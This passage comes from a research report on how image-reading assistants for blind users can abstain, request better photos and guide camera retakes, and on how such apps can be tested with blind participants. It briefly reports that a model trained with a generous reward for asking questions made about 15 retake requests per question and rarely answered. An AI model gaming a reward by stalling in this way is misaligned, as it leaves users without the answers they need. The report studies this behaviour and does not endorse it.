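ReFrain with a 0.5% limit is clearly better than CLIP-UP here, but not clearly better than plain fine-tuning. Fine-tuning produced about 680 more correct abstentions than ReFrain and about 100 fewer right answers, a ratio of nearly seven to one. If the share of unanswerable questions were the same as in VizWiz, the ratio would be about three to one. Fine-tuning is the better choice on these figures if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right answer does good, and for medicine the harm is much greater than the good.

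ReFrain can exceed its limit on lost answers when it sees new questions. With a 1% limit, it lost 1.24% of the answers in this test. On a separate set of science diagrams, ReFrain with a 0.5% limit raised correct abstentions from 21.7% to 66.1% without losing any right answers. Fine-tuning reached 71.0%, losing four right answers and correcting five wrong ones.

Fine-tuning on refusals was most likely to undo what the model had learned most recently. Earlier training on answering had corrected 57 of the model's mistakes, and fine-tuning on refusals reversed 34 of those corrections. It lost only 106 of the 4,850 answers that had been right all along. Some of this difference is expected, because questions that a model has only just learned to answer are probably harder. But a builder who trains a model to read blurred labels and then trains it to abstain should test it on the same labels again,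 because it may have stopped answering questions about them.

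## Asking for a better photo

When an app declines a question about a pill bottle, the user still doesn't know what the bottle contains. "Please take another photo" is little help to someone who can't see what was wrong with the first one, so the app's reply should also explain whether another photo would help and, if so, what to change.

### Which problems another photo can fix

The right request depends on what prevented an answer, and sometimes the app can fix the problem without bothering the user.

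| Problem | What to ask the user | What the app can do |
|---|---|---|
| The label runs off the left edge | Move the phone to the left | Signal when the whole label is in view |
| The print is too small | Move the phone closer | Zoom in, if the photo is sharp enough |
| The phone moved | Hold the phone still | Take the photo once the phone is steady |
| The phone is too close to focus | Move the phone back | Delay the photo until it is in focus |
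| The photo is too dark | Turn on a light | Turn on the flashlight |
| A light leaves a bright spot on the label | Tilt the package | Turn off the flash |
| A finger covers the lens | Move your fingers | – |
| The text is sideways | Nothing | Rotate the photo |
| The text is on another side | Turn the package | – |
| No photo could show the answer | Nothing | Explain why |

Some of these fixes conflict. Moving closer makes small print larger but can push the edge of the label out of the frame. Distance is also hard to judge without seeing the screen. "I don't know how far away from the object to hold the phone," one blind participant said in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024). "Move the phone back by about the width of your hand" is therefore a better request than "move back".

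When a photo has several flaws, the app should ask for the change most likely to make the question answerable. With the Mucinex box in Garg and colleagues' test, better framing alone was enough for three of the four models. Asking the user to fix the blur and rotation too would have added work for little benefit. If a photo is almost black, the app should ask for more light first, because it can't determine which way the phone should move until then.

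### Choosing a direction

In *Right this way*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether VLMs can tell a user which way to move the camera. In their task, Directional Guidance, the model sees a photo and a question and picks one of six options. Four are to move the camera left, right, up or down. The other two are to leave the photo unchanged and "none of the other options", which means moving the camera won't help.

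To build the test set, 26 people reviewed about 1,400 unanswerable VizWiz questions, and four others checked their labels. This produced 291 questions where moving the camera in one direction might help and 230 where it would not. Liu and colleagues added 300 answerable questions, for a total of 821. Among the 291, the correct direction was left for 38.5% and right for 29.6%.

The test leaves out nearly two thirds of the original unanswerable questions, either because reviewers disagreed about them or because the photo needed something else, such as zooming, rotating or a different exposure. The instructions also listed obstructions as a case where no adjustment would help, although a user can easily move a finger off the lens.

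### Making training examples by cropping

Liu and colleagues created their training examples automatically, from answerable VizWiz questions for which people had marked the part of the photo that contains the answer. The method has four steps:

1. Check that the model answers the question correctly from the original photo.
2. Crop the photo so that part of the relevant object is missing.
3. Ask the model the same question about the cropped photo.
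4. If it is still right, label the example "leave it unchanged". If it is now wrong, use the direction that would bring the missing part back.

Suppose a photo shows a can whose label runs from pixel 200 to pixel 600, counting from the left. When asked "What's in this can?", the model correctly answers "kidney beans". Cropping out the left 20% of the label removes everything before pixel 280. The model still answers "kidney beans", so the example is marked "leave it unchanged". Cropping out the left 60% removes everything before pixel 440, and the model now answers "green beans".

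To decide whether that counts as wrong, the method calculates the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer, ignoring words like "the":

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{matching words}}{\text{words in the model's answer}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

If the threshold is 0.6, the answer fails and the cropped photo gets the label "left". But if the model had answered only "beans", its precision would have been 1, and the label would have been "leave it unchanged" even though the crop hid the word "kidney". The same rule could accept a medicine's name without its strength.

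Every direction label from this method comes with proof that the retake would work, because the model answered correctly from the uncropped photo. The labels also reflect what that particular model can read.

The examples for "none of the other options" are less convincing. GPT-4 rewrote vague questions to name an object, and Liu and colleagues paired each question with an unrelated photo. A question about a laptop's colour might go with a photo that shows no laptop. But a user could still take another photo that includes the laptop, so an app should not assume from this label that a retake is pointless.

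### What the training achieved

The table gives accuracy before and after training for the open models, and without training for OpenAI's models. The trained models learned from crops of 10% to 90%, with the six options always in the same order.

| Model | All 821 questions | The 291 direction questions |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B | 31% → 47% | 4% → 45% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 42% → 58% | 10% → 44% |
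| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 53% → 63% | 1% → 43% |
| GPT-4V | 59% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 19% |

These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They also show that the overall score can be misleading, because a model that never suggested a direction could still score 65% by getting the other 530 questions right. GPT-4o's 60% came mostly from those questions. It must have got about 83% of them right.

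The percentages imply that training gave LLaVA-1.5 13B about 120 more correct directions and about 40 fewer right answers on the other questions. In another setting, with crops of 30% to 70% and the options shuffled, the model got 52% of the directions right but only 54% of all questions. That version would more often ask users to move the phone when they didn't need to, or when moving it wouldn't help.

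Even 43% on directions is not far above the 38.5% a program would get by always answering "left", although that program would be wrong whenever the correct answer was something else.

Before training, the models often gave the opposite direction. When the two 7B models answered "left", the correct answer was "right" about as often as it was "left". They may have detected that something was cut off at one side, but not which side. Liu and colleagues didn't test the cause, but they cite earlier findings that VLMs perform poorly on relative directions.

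The wording may add to the confusion. If the left half of a label is cut off, the visible half is at the left edge of the photo. The user has to move the camera left, which moves the label right in the picture. Models learn from many captions that describe where things are, but probably from few that explain how to move a camera.

Training on cropped photos greatly reduced these opposite errors. They are the worst mistakes in this task because following the advice can move the rest of the label out of view.

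The task allows only one direction, so a model can't ask the user to move up and left. It also doesn't cover moving back, how far to move, or what to do about blur, light or rotation. Nobody took a second photo, so the scores measure whether the advice matched the label, not whether it led to an answer.

Liu and colleagues also noticed that users often took another photo and then asked a different question. One VizWiz question begins, "Alright see if you can see the ORCA serial number now", which makes sense only as part of a longer exchange. An app should keep the original question and apply it to the new photo so the user doesn't have to repeat it.

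### How current apps guide the user

Several apps help the user before the photo is taken. Microsoft's *Seeing AI app is now available in the iOS App Store* describes beeps that get faster as the phone nears a barcode, until the app detects the whole code and takes the photo. For a printed page, Seeing AI announces which edges and corners are missing, then says "Hold steady" and takes the photo, according to a review by the American Foundation for the Blind.

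Lookout, Google's Android app for blind and low-vision people, also guides users as they photograph a document. If text is hard to read, Google's *Use Lookout to explore your surroundings* advises moving it closer or farther away, or turning the phone between portrait and landscape. Lookout can turn on the flashlight automatically. On most phones, it also gives the direction and distance to objects such as doors and cups.

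Google's Pixel phones have a camera feature called Guided Frame. Google's *4 new AI-powered Pixel and Android accessibility updates* describes how the feature tells the user to tilt or pan, warns that "lighting is low" and takes the photo automatically. Android Authority reported that Google was also planning Guided Vision for its Gemini assistant, which would use voice prompts to help the user reframe the view or centre an object before asking about it.

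Most of these features look for something the app knows in advance, such as a barcode, a page or a face. An app doesn't need to know what the user wants to read to tell when all four corners of a page are visible. But if the user wants the expiry date on a milk carton, a well-centred photo of the front may be useless.

Be My AI accepts any question, but it gives advice on a photo after the user has taken it. Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025), in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models*, got the app to output its model's instructions. These allow the model to ask for a new picture from another angle and require it to suggest calling a volunteer if it is unsure of its answer. They don't mention how to describe the change the user should make. This fits an example in *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), where Be My AI couldn't explain how to adjust the camera to get a clearer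 image. Be My Eyes' *How to Get the Most Out of Be My AI* gives general tips instead, such as centring the object and standing with your back to the light.

Live video could let users ask open questions and get guidance while they aim the camera. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT's video mode gave effective guidance and answers when the scene was static, but it also hallucinated and made wrong assumptions about what blind users could see.

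### Measuring guidance while aiming

Live guidance can help people centre an object. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (Ryskeldiev, 2026) describes a prototype for blind people who sell things online. It detects the item ten times a second and announces its position on a three-by-three grid, and the user taps to take the photo once the item is centred. When four blind or low-vision people tried it, their items were on average 46 pixels from the centre, compared with 123 with Seeing AI and 127 with the iPad's own camera.

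Four people are too few for a precise estimate, and the test measured centring, not whether the photos answered a question. The prototype lets users ask about the photo afterwards, so a follow-up study could measure both. Running detection so often also drains the battery and heats the phone.

*AIDEN* (2025) uses beeps and vibrations that speed up as the object nears the centre of the picture, like a Geiger counter. Users can tell whether they are getting closer but not which way to move, so they have to try a direction and listen. With a spoken "left", they know which way to move but not when to stop. Using speech for direction and beeps for distance would solve both problems.

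### Asking more than once

A user may need two or three photos to get an answer. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy et al., 2026) tests 22 VLMs on such exchanges, using image sequences from seven existing datasets. In the first image, the object is blurred, badly cropped, blocked or otherwise hard to identify. The model can name the object, decline to answer or request a change, such as moving an obstacle or rotating the object. Each request brings the next image, until the model answers, declines or runs out of requests.

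The models identified 79.8% of the objects when given a clear image at the start, but an average of only 17.5% when they had to ask for one. GPT-5.2 got 24.8% and made 0.2 requests per question. That score overstates its ability because it includes 93.6% accuracy on badly cropped images from COCO, a well-known public dataset, which GPT-5.2 achieved without asking for help. De Min and colleagues suspect that such models had seen those images in training. On the other six sets, GPT-5.2 averaged about 13%.

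Some models asked more often, but not because they understood what would help. When De Min and colleagues replaced the useful requests with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding a video when the image was a drawing, one version of LLaVA-NeXT chose them more often than it had chosen the useful ones (49% against 37%).

Hinting to the model that a request might help raised average accuracy to 25.8%, but in 16% of cases the model kept asking until it reached the limit. Showing the model the earlier images and requests also made it ask more, and accuracy fell by 7 points. A retake app needs that history to avoid giving the same advice twice, so it should enforce its own limit on retakes instead of relying on the model to stop.

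Training worked better than prompting. De Min and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, $r$ for a valid request and 0 for anything else. If the model has a chance $p$ of answering correctly, answering earns more on average than asking when

$$p > r$$

At $r = 0.5$, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 37.4%, with 0.9 requests per question. At $r = 0.75$ it reached 38.6% with 1.2 requests. But at $r = 1$, asking was always at least as good as answering, and the model made 15.1 requests per question and rarely gave a correct answer. (LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B avoided this, reaching 40.7% with 3.7 requests.)

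The models trained on only two of the seven kinds of image but also improved on the others. However, the reward treats a wrong answer and an abstention the same, which is unsuitable for reading medicine labels. The simulated user also carries out every request perfectly, while a blind person may move the phone too far or turn a box to the wrong side.

### Predicting which view will help

Research on robots comes closer to measuring what a retake achieves, because a robot can move its camera and try the question again. *Toward Ambulatory Vision* (Koo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose how far to turn and move before another model answers from the new view. The researchers first gave it examples of good moves, then rewarded moves that led to a right answer. The table shows accuracy in simulated rooms and a percentage score for answers in real ones.

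| View used to answer | Simulated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Original view | 42.4 | 58.7 |
| After a move chosen by untrained Qwen | 50.2 | 55.0 |
| After a move chosen by GPT-5 | 72.1 | 64.9 |
| After a move chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.3 | 63.7 |
| After a move chosen by trained Qwen | 83.7 | 70.7 |
| Known good view | 84.9 | 78.1 |

In the real rooms, untrained Qwen's moves made the answers worse. The trained model gained 12.0 of the 19.4 points between the original view and the good one (62%), while GPT-5 gained 32%. The same calculation would work for blind users' retakes, with a sighted helper's photo as the good view.

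Sakamoto, Azuma and colleagues (2026), in *Rendering-Free Lookahead for Question-Guided Active Vision*, choose moves by predicting how answerable the question will be afterwards. During training, software renders the view after each possible move, and a VLM judges whether that view is sufficient. With $\ell_{yes}$ and $\ell_{no}$ for the VLM's scores for "yes" and "no", the answerability of a view is

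$$A = \frac{e^{\ell_{yes}}}{e^{\ell_{yes}} + e^{\ell_{no}}}$$

A second model learns to predict these values from the current view, so it doesn't need to render anything when in use. It also learns to consider two moves at a time, since the first may reveal little by itself. For example, a user might have to turn a medicine box over and then move closer to read the date.

This method averaged 3.05 on a scale of 1 to 5 across 377 test questions in unfamiliar simulated rooms. The same VLM averaged 2.14 when it chose moves directly, and GPT-5.1 averaged 2.81. A phone app could rank possible requests the same way, but it would need training examples of people handling packages. Cropping photos can't produce these examples, because a photo of the front of a box doesn't show the back.

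Models can also learn to specify how far to move. *See, Remember, Explore* (2026) trains a model on about 100,000 simulated examples to give a direction and a distance when its view is insufficient. A robot can move exactly 25 centimetres, but a person holding a phone would probably need live feedback as well.

### Scoring a retake loop

A test of retakes should include everyone whose first photo was insufficient and measure how many eventually got a right answer. People who gave up should count as failures, because otherwise an app could score better by frustrating everyone except the users with easy questions. The test should count wrong answers separately, because a second photo can lead a model that had safely abstained to give a confident wrong answer.

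The test also needs a comparison group whose app asks for another photo without giving advice, because some second photos will be better by chance. If 40% of people get an answer after unguided retakes and 55% after guided ones, the guidance added only 15 percentage points.

The number of photos and the total time show how much effort it took to get an answer. *Sighted by Default* (2025), which tested live assistance for blind and low-vision people, set limits of 180 seconds for finding an object and 240 seconds for navigation, and treated longer attempts as failures. It also counted replies with instructions such as "look at", which a blind user can't act on. A retake test could use the same measures and also count requests that reverse the previous one, such as "left" followed by "right".

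The test set should include some questions that no photo can answer and some that the first photo already answers. A retake request is wasted in both cases.

An app also needs a rule for when to stop. As in effective reliability, let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one cost $c$. Let handing over to a person be worth $v$, which is less than 1 because it takes time and may cost some privacy, and let another photo cost $d$. If the next photo has a chance $q$ of leading to a right answer and $w$ of leading to a wrong one, and the app hands over if it still can't answer, one more photo is worthwhile when

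$$q(1-v) - w(c+v) > d$$

Suppose $v = 0.5$, $d = 0.1$, $q = 0.4$ and $w = 0.01$. For a question about a pillow, with $c = 1$, the left side is 0.185, so the app should ask for another photo. For a question about pills, with $c = 10$, the left side is 0.095, which is just low enough that the app should suggest asking a person instead. If the user retakes the pillow photo and it still isn't good enough, $q$ will probably be lower for the next attempt. At $q = 0.15$, the left side is at most 0.075, so the app should suggest asking a person about the pillow too.

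A builder can estimate $q$ and $w$ by recording what happens after each first, second and third retake, separately for each type of question and flaw. When the app hands over to a volunteer, it should offer to send the question and photos so the volunteer doesn't have to start again. The user should decide whether to send them, since a photo of a prescription may show things they would rather not share.

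## Checking that abstention helps blind users

A correct abstention helps only if the user understands it and knows what to do next. What users do with the wrong answers the model still gives also matters. Benchmarks can't measure either of these, so a builder has to study the people who use the app.

### What users learn from a failed photo

Garg and colleagues ran their survey in March 2025 and published it in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They tested the questions on two groups of ten people, then recruited through their own mailing lists and those of two American organizations for blind people. Respondents had to be adults in the United States who used a screen reader and regularly had AI describe images. The researchers received 97 responses and removed 11 as duplicates or poor quality, leaving 86. More than 80% of the remaining respondents had a bachelor's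 degree and all used AI descriptions regularly, so the results are weak evidence about beginners or people who tried such apps and gave up.

Most respondents (62.8%) usually needed two or three photos to get the information they wanted, and nearly half said the process took two to four minutes. Of the 73 people who named the hardest part, 49 chose taking a good photo.

They also learned little from the photos that failed. When the tool rejected a photo, only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident that they knew why. Be My AI's feedback on photos drew 26 positive comments and 21 mixed or negative ones. One person could tell that a photo was unclear but not whether the cause was lighting, placement or angle. Another wrote that "you have to tell someone how to fix it", pointing out that many users have been blind since birth.

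Users may also blame themselves for the model's mistakes. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six people, one of whom blamed failed identifications on lighting and distance, calling them "garbage in, garbage out." But a model can fail on a readable photo, as three did with the can of kidney beans. If one of them had declined to answer and called the photo too blurry, the user would have tried to fix a usable photo. "I couldn't read this label" is more accurate, and the app could add that a person might be able to read it.

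### Whether users notice wrong answers

More than half of the survey's respondents said they rarely or never asked a sighted person to check a product caption. Respondents complained most often about accurate captions that left out something critical, and least often about captions that were completely made up. But they could only report the errors they noticed. Someone listening for a yogurt's flavour will notice if it's missing, but an invented flavour sounds like a real one, so the survey probably understates how often captions are made up.

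Some respondents discovered errors late or by luck. One put on the wrong variety of lotion and learned from someone else that it had left a white cast on their skin. Another became suspicious when a prescription was taking too long to finish, and called the pharmacy. In another case, an app misidentified canned pears as peaches. That mistake would have kept the can away from the husband with the peach allergy, but the reverse mistake could have put him in danger.

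Huh and colleagues measured how convincing answers sound by asking 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people to rate long answers that GPT-4V, Gemini or the expert describers wrote to VizWiz questions. Some of the blind raters also heard a short description of the photo, and some of the sighted raters saw the photo itself.

The blind raters found the answers highly plausible, averaging 0.84 out of 1, whatever their source. But sighted raters who could see the photos rated Gemini's answers much less correct than the others. In interviews, the blind raters said that answers seemed more correct when they were detailed and less correct when they expressed doubt. Gemini's answers were brief and had little detail, but people trusted them because they rarely expressed doubt.

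Blind raters also found GPT-4V's frequent remarks about blur repetitive and unnecessary, except when the remarks explained why the model couldn't answer. An app should therefore mention blur only when it affects the reply.

Sighted raters are a poor substitute for blind ones in judging how believable a wrong answer is. Even without the photo, they found wrong answers less plausible than the blind raters did. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) used 25 sighted annotators, guided by input from six blind or low-vision people, because recruiting enough blind people was impractical. Sighted annotators can't judge whether a blind pedestrian would believe a wrong direction, though they can check whether a car is on the left.

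Everyday use shows a similar pattern. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, users rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5, although 22.2% of its replies to answerable questions contained false information. The ratings also covered the app's opening descriptions, 92% of which had no errors, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. Still, low ratings typically came when users could check the answer immediately. For example, when one participant asked whether a cheese had blue mould on it, the app said no, but a friend nearby could see the mould.

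### How blind people check an answer

*Misfitting With AI* (2024) found that blind people try out tools when little is at stake, use their other senses, ask sighted people and compare apps. One participant in Sakib and colleagues' study scans a can's barcode first, then checks whether the AI also identifies it as beans. Another takes three or four photos from different angles and trusts the answer if it stays the same.

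Background knowledge also helps users catch errors. A participant in *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught a wrong measurement because they knew the subject, though the system's answer gave no sign of uncertainty.

Users also question the app directly. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 11 blind people using Be My AI in a lab and then in daily life for ten days. When the app gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, one participant asked whether it was $69.99, and the app corrected itself. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had checked the photo again or just agreed with the participant. Asking "What is the price?" in a new chat would be a better check because it doesn't suggest an answer.

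Hong and Kacorri, in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured how often users catch an app's mistakes. Twelve blind or low-vision people identified 15 products at home, twice each, with an app that said "Don't know" when its confidence was low. The app still gave each person an average of about seven wrong names, and participants caught 49% of them. They did no better the second time. Products that feel alike, such as Coke and Diet Coke, were probably the hardest to check. Participants knew that their task was to find errors, so people using the app while cooking dinner may catch fewer.

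When the app answered "Don't know", it gave no advice. Participants most often responded by turning the object to show another side (119 recorded cases), and in ten cases they changed nothing. They had to keep taking photos until the app named a product, so an abstention could delay a wrong answer but could not end the attempt.

An app can make checking easier by showing where models disagree. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), Chen, Iyer and Pavel gave 15 blind or low-vision people nine difficult images, six of them from VizWiz. For each image, participants got a single description, a list of nine descriptions from three models, or a summary of where the nine agreed and differed.

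| | Single description | List of nine | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged as unreliable, per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Claims rightly flagged as wrong or speculative, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People flagged nearly five times as many claims with the summary as with a single description, and most of their flags were right. However, nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one does. The study doesn't report what share of the errors people missed, so the lower reliability ratings don't prove that their trust had become accurate. Disagreement between the models also misled one participant, who rejected a correct detail about Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it.

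### Refusing, guessing or giving part of the answer

Suppose a photo of a Mucinex box shows the brand clearly, but the strength is blurred. The app could refuse ("I can't read this box"), give a tentative answer ("This is probably Mucinex, maximum strength") or give a partial one ("This is Mucinex, but I can't read the strength").

A plain refusal is quick to hear and gives the user nothing false to act on. A participant in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study was searching for a TV remote and wished the app had just said "we don't see the remote", so that she could take the next photo sooner. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a blind participant preferred "I don't know" to an answer that only sounded right, though that study was about technical support, not photos.

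But people tire of refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 members of the general public to rate a series of text answers. Participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. The explanations cited missing or conflicting information, which users could do nothing about, so advice on how to fix a photo might work better. Occasional refusals also didn't lead participants to consider a system's other answers more accurate, so a builder can't assume that users will notice an app's caution and trust its answers more.

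Part of the case for tentative answers is that some users ask for them. In a study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, one participant wanted "best-effort estimates with caveats" when the app couldn't determine something, and another wanted it to say "this is probably..." when it was unsure.

Stated doubt helps users spot wrong answers only if it accompanies wrong answers more often than right ones. An app that adds "probably" to everything will make people doubt its good answers too. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 210 people, who were not blind users, judged whether an AI system had placed the right puzzle piece. When its messages were generic, people rated right and wrong placements almost the same. With hedged messages, the ratings differed by 27.7 points out of 100, about as much as when people could see the board. In an extra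 condition called "self-hedged", people's confidence in the placements also fell, but the difference between right and wrong placements was only 8.8 points.

A description that doesn't hedge can also mislead. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study judged a description of a chart very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

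A caveat should also suggest a check that the user can carry out. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues give one example that describes some fruit as probably ripe and advises checking its softness and smell, which a blind person can do. Their other example identifies a chocolate cake and advises checking the label for allergens, which is little use to someone who can't read it.

A partial answer gives the user the useful information without guessing the rest. Participants in *Sighted by Default* wanted the AI to disclose its uncertainty, and one warned against systems that fill in the parts they can't see without saying so. The partial answer has to specify what's missing, since survey respondents were already frustrated by captions like "beans" that didn't give the type. A user who knows the brand can also combine that with what they can feel or remember.

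A partial answer may not give users the detail they need. Knowing that a can is some kind of Coke, for example, doesn't help someone who needs the diet version. A model may also misread the legible part, as when GPT-4.1 described a yogurt as an aluminum can.

None of these studies compared all three replies in tests with blind users. On the present evidence, the best default seems to be to give a partial answer, state what is missing, and explain how to fix it. A plain refusal fits when nothing useful is legible or the object isn't in the photo. Tentative answers suit questions where a mistake would do little harm or the user can check by touch or smell, but an app should not guess the name or strength of a medicine.

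### A test with blind users

A builder could compare the three replies, along with a version that always answers, as follows:

1. **Recruit blind people with different levels of experience.** Include people who have never used such an app and people who have been blind since birth. All of Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' participants were already expert users.
2. **Have them take their own photos at home.** Use some of their belongings and a kit of products that the researchers have already identified, including pairs that feel the same. Each person should try every version of the app, in varying order, with different products.
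3. **Plant failures.** Cover some expiry dates with tape so that no photo can show them. For a few products chosen in advance, have the app replace its answer with a plausible wrong one. Use sealed food and empty medicine boxes, and make sure nobody eats or takes anything. Tell participants at the start that some answers may be wrong, and afterwards which ones were.
4. **Ask for an action.** "Put the decaffeinated coffee in the left-hand bag" is closer to real use than "Is this answer correct?" People should be free to take another photo, call a sighted helper or give up.
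5. **Record what happens.** Log every photo, reply and action, and how long each task takes. Sighted reviewers should then judge whether each photo could answer the question, without seeing the app's reply.

The main measure of mistaken trust is the share of wrong answers that people act on:

$$T = \frac{\text{wrong answers acted on}}{\text{wrong answers given}}$$

In Hong and Kacorri's study, accepting a wrong name would count toward $T$, which makes $T$ about 0.51. The test should also record how often people reject right answers, because someone who distrusts every answer would have a perfect $T$ of zero. Participants in their study rejected only about 4% of right answers.

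$T$ can also make a safer app look worse. Suppose that in 100 tasks, an app that always answers gives 20 wrong answers and people act on 10 of them, so $T$ is 0.5. A more cautious app gives 8 wrong answers, but they are harder to spot and people act on 5, so $T$ is about 0.63. The cautious app halves the number of wrong answers people act on, so the report should include that number as well as $T$.

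Needless retakes that the app requested should be reported separately from those that people chose to take, since some users routinely photograph things several times as a check. A task counts as completed if the right product ends up in the right bag within the time limit. Tasks that needed a sighted helper should also be listed separately.

User satisfaction should not be the main result. In a study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, one participant told the app it had been "helpful" although she had not found the door from its replies alone.

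The number of participants depends on how much people differ. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference in $T$ between two versions for the same person, and $\delta$ is the smallest average difference worth detecting, the test needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people for an 80% chance of detecting it. In Hong and Kacorri's study, the share of errors that people caught had a standard deviation of 0.32. If $\sigma$ is similar, 20 people are enough to detect a difference of 0.2, but a difference of 0.1 requires about 80.

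After the session, participants should keep using the app for a few weeks, without planted errors, because trust changes with use. One participant in a study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gradually stopped checking the app's answers after it had been right many times. A second session with new planted errors would show whether participants had become less likely to catch them.
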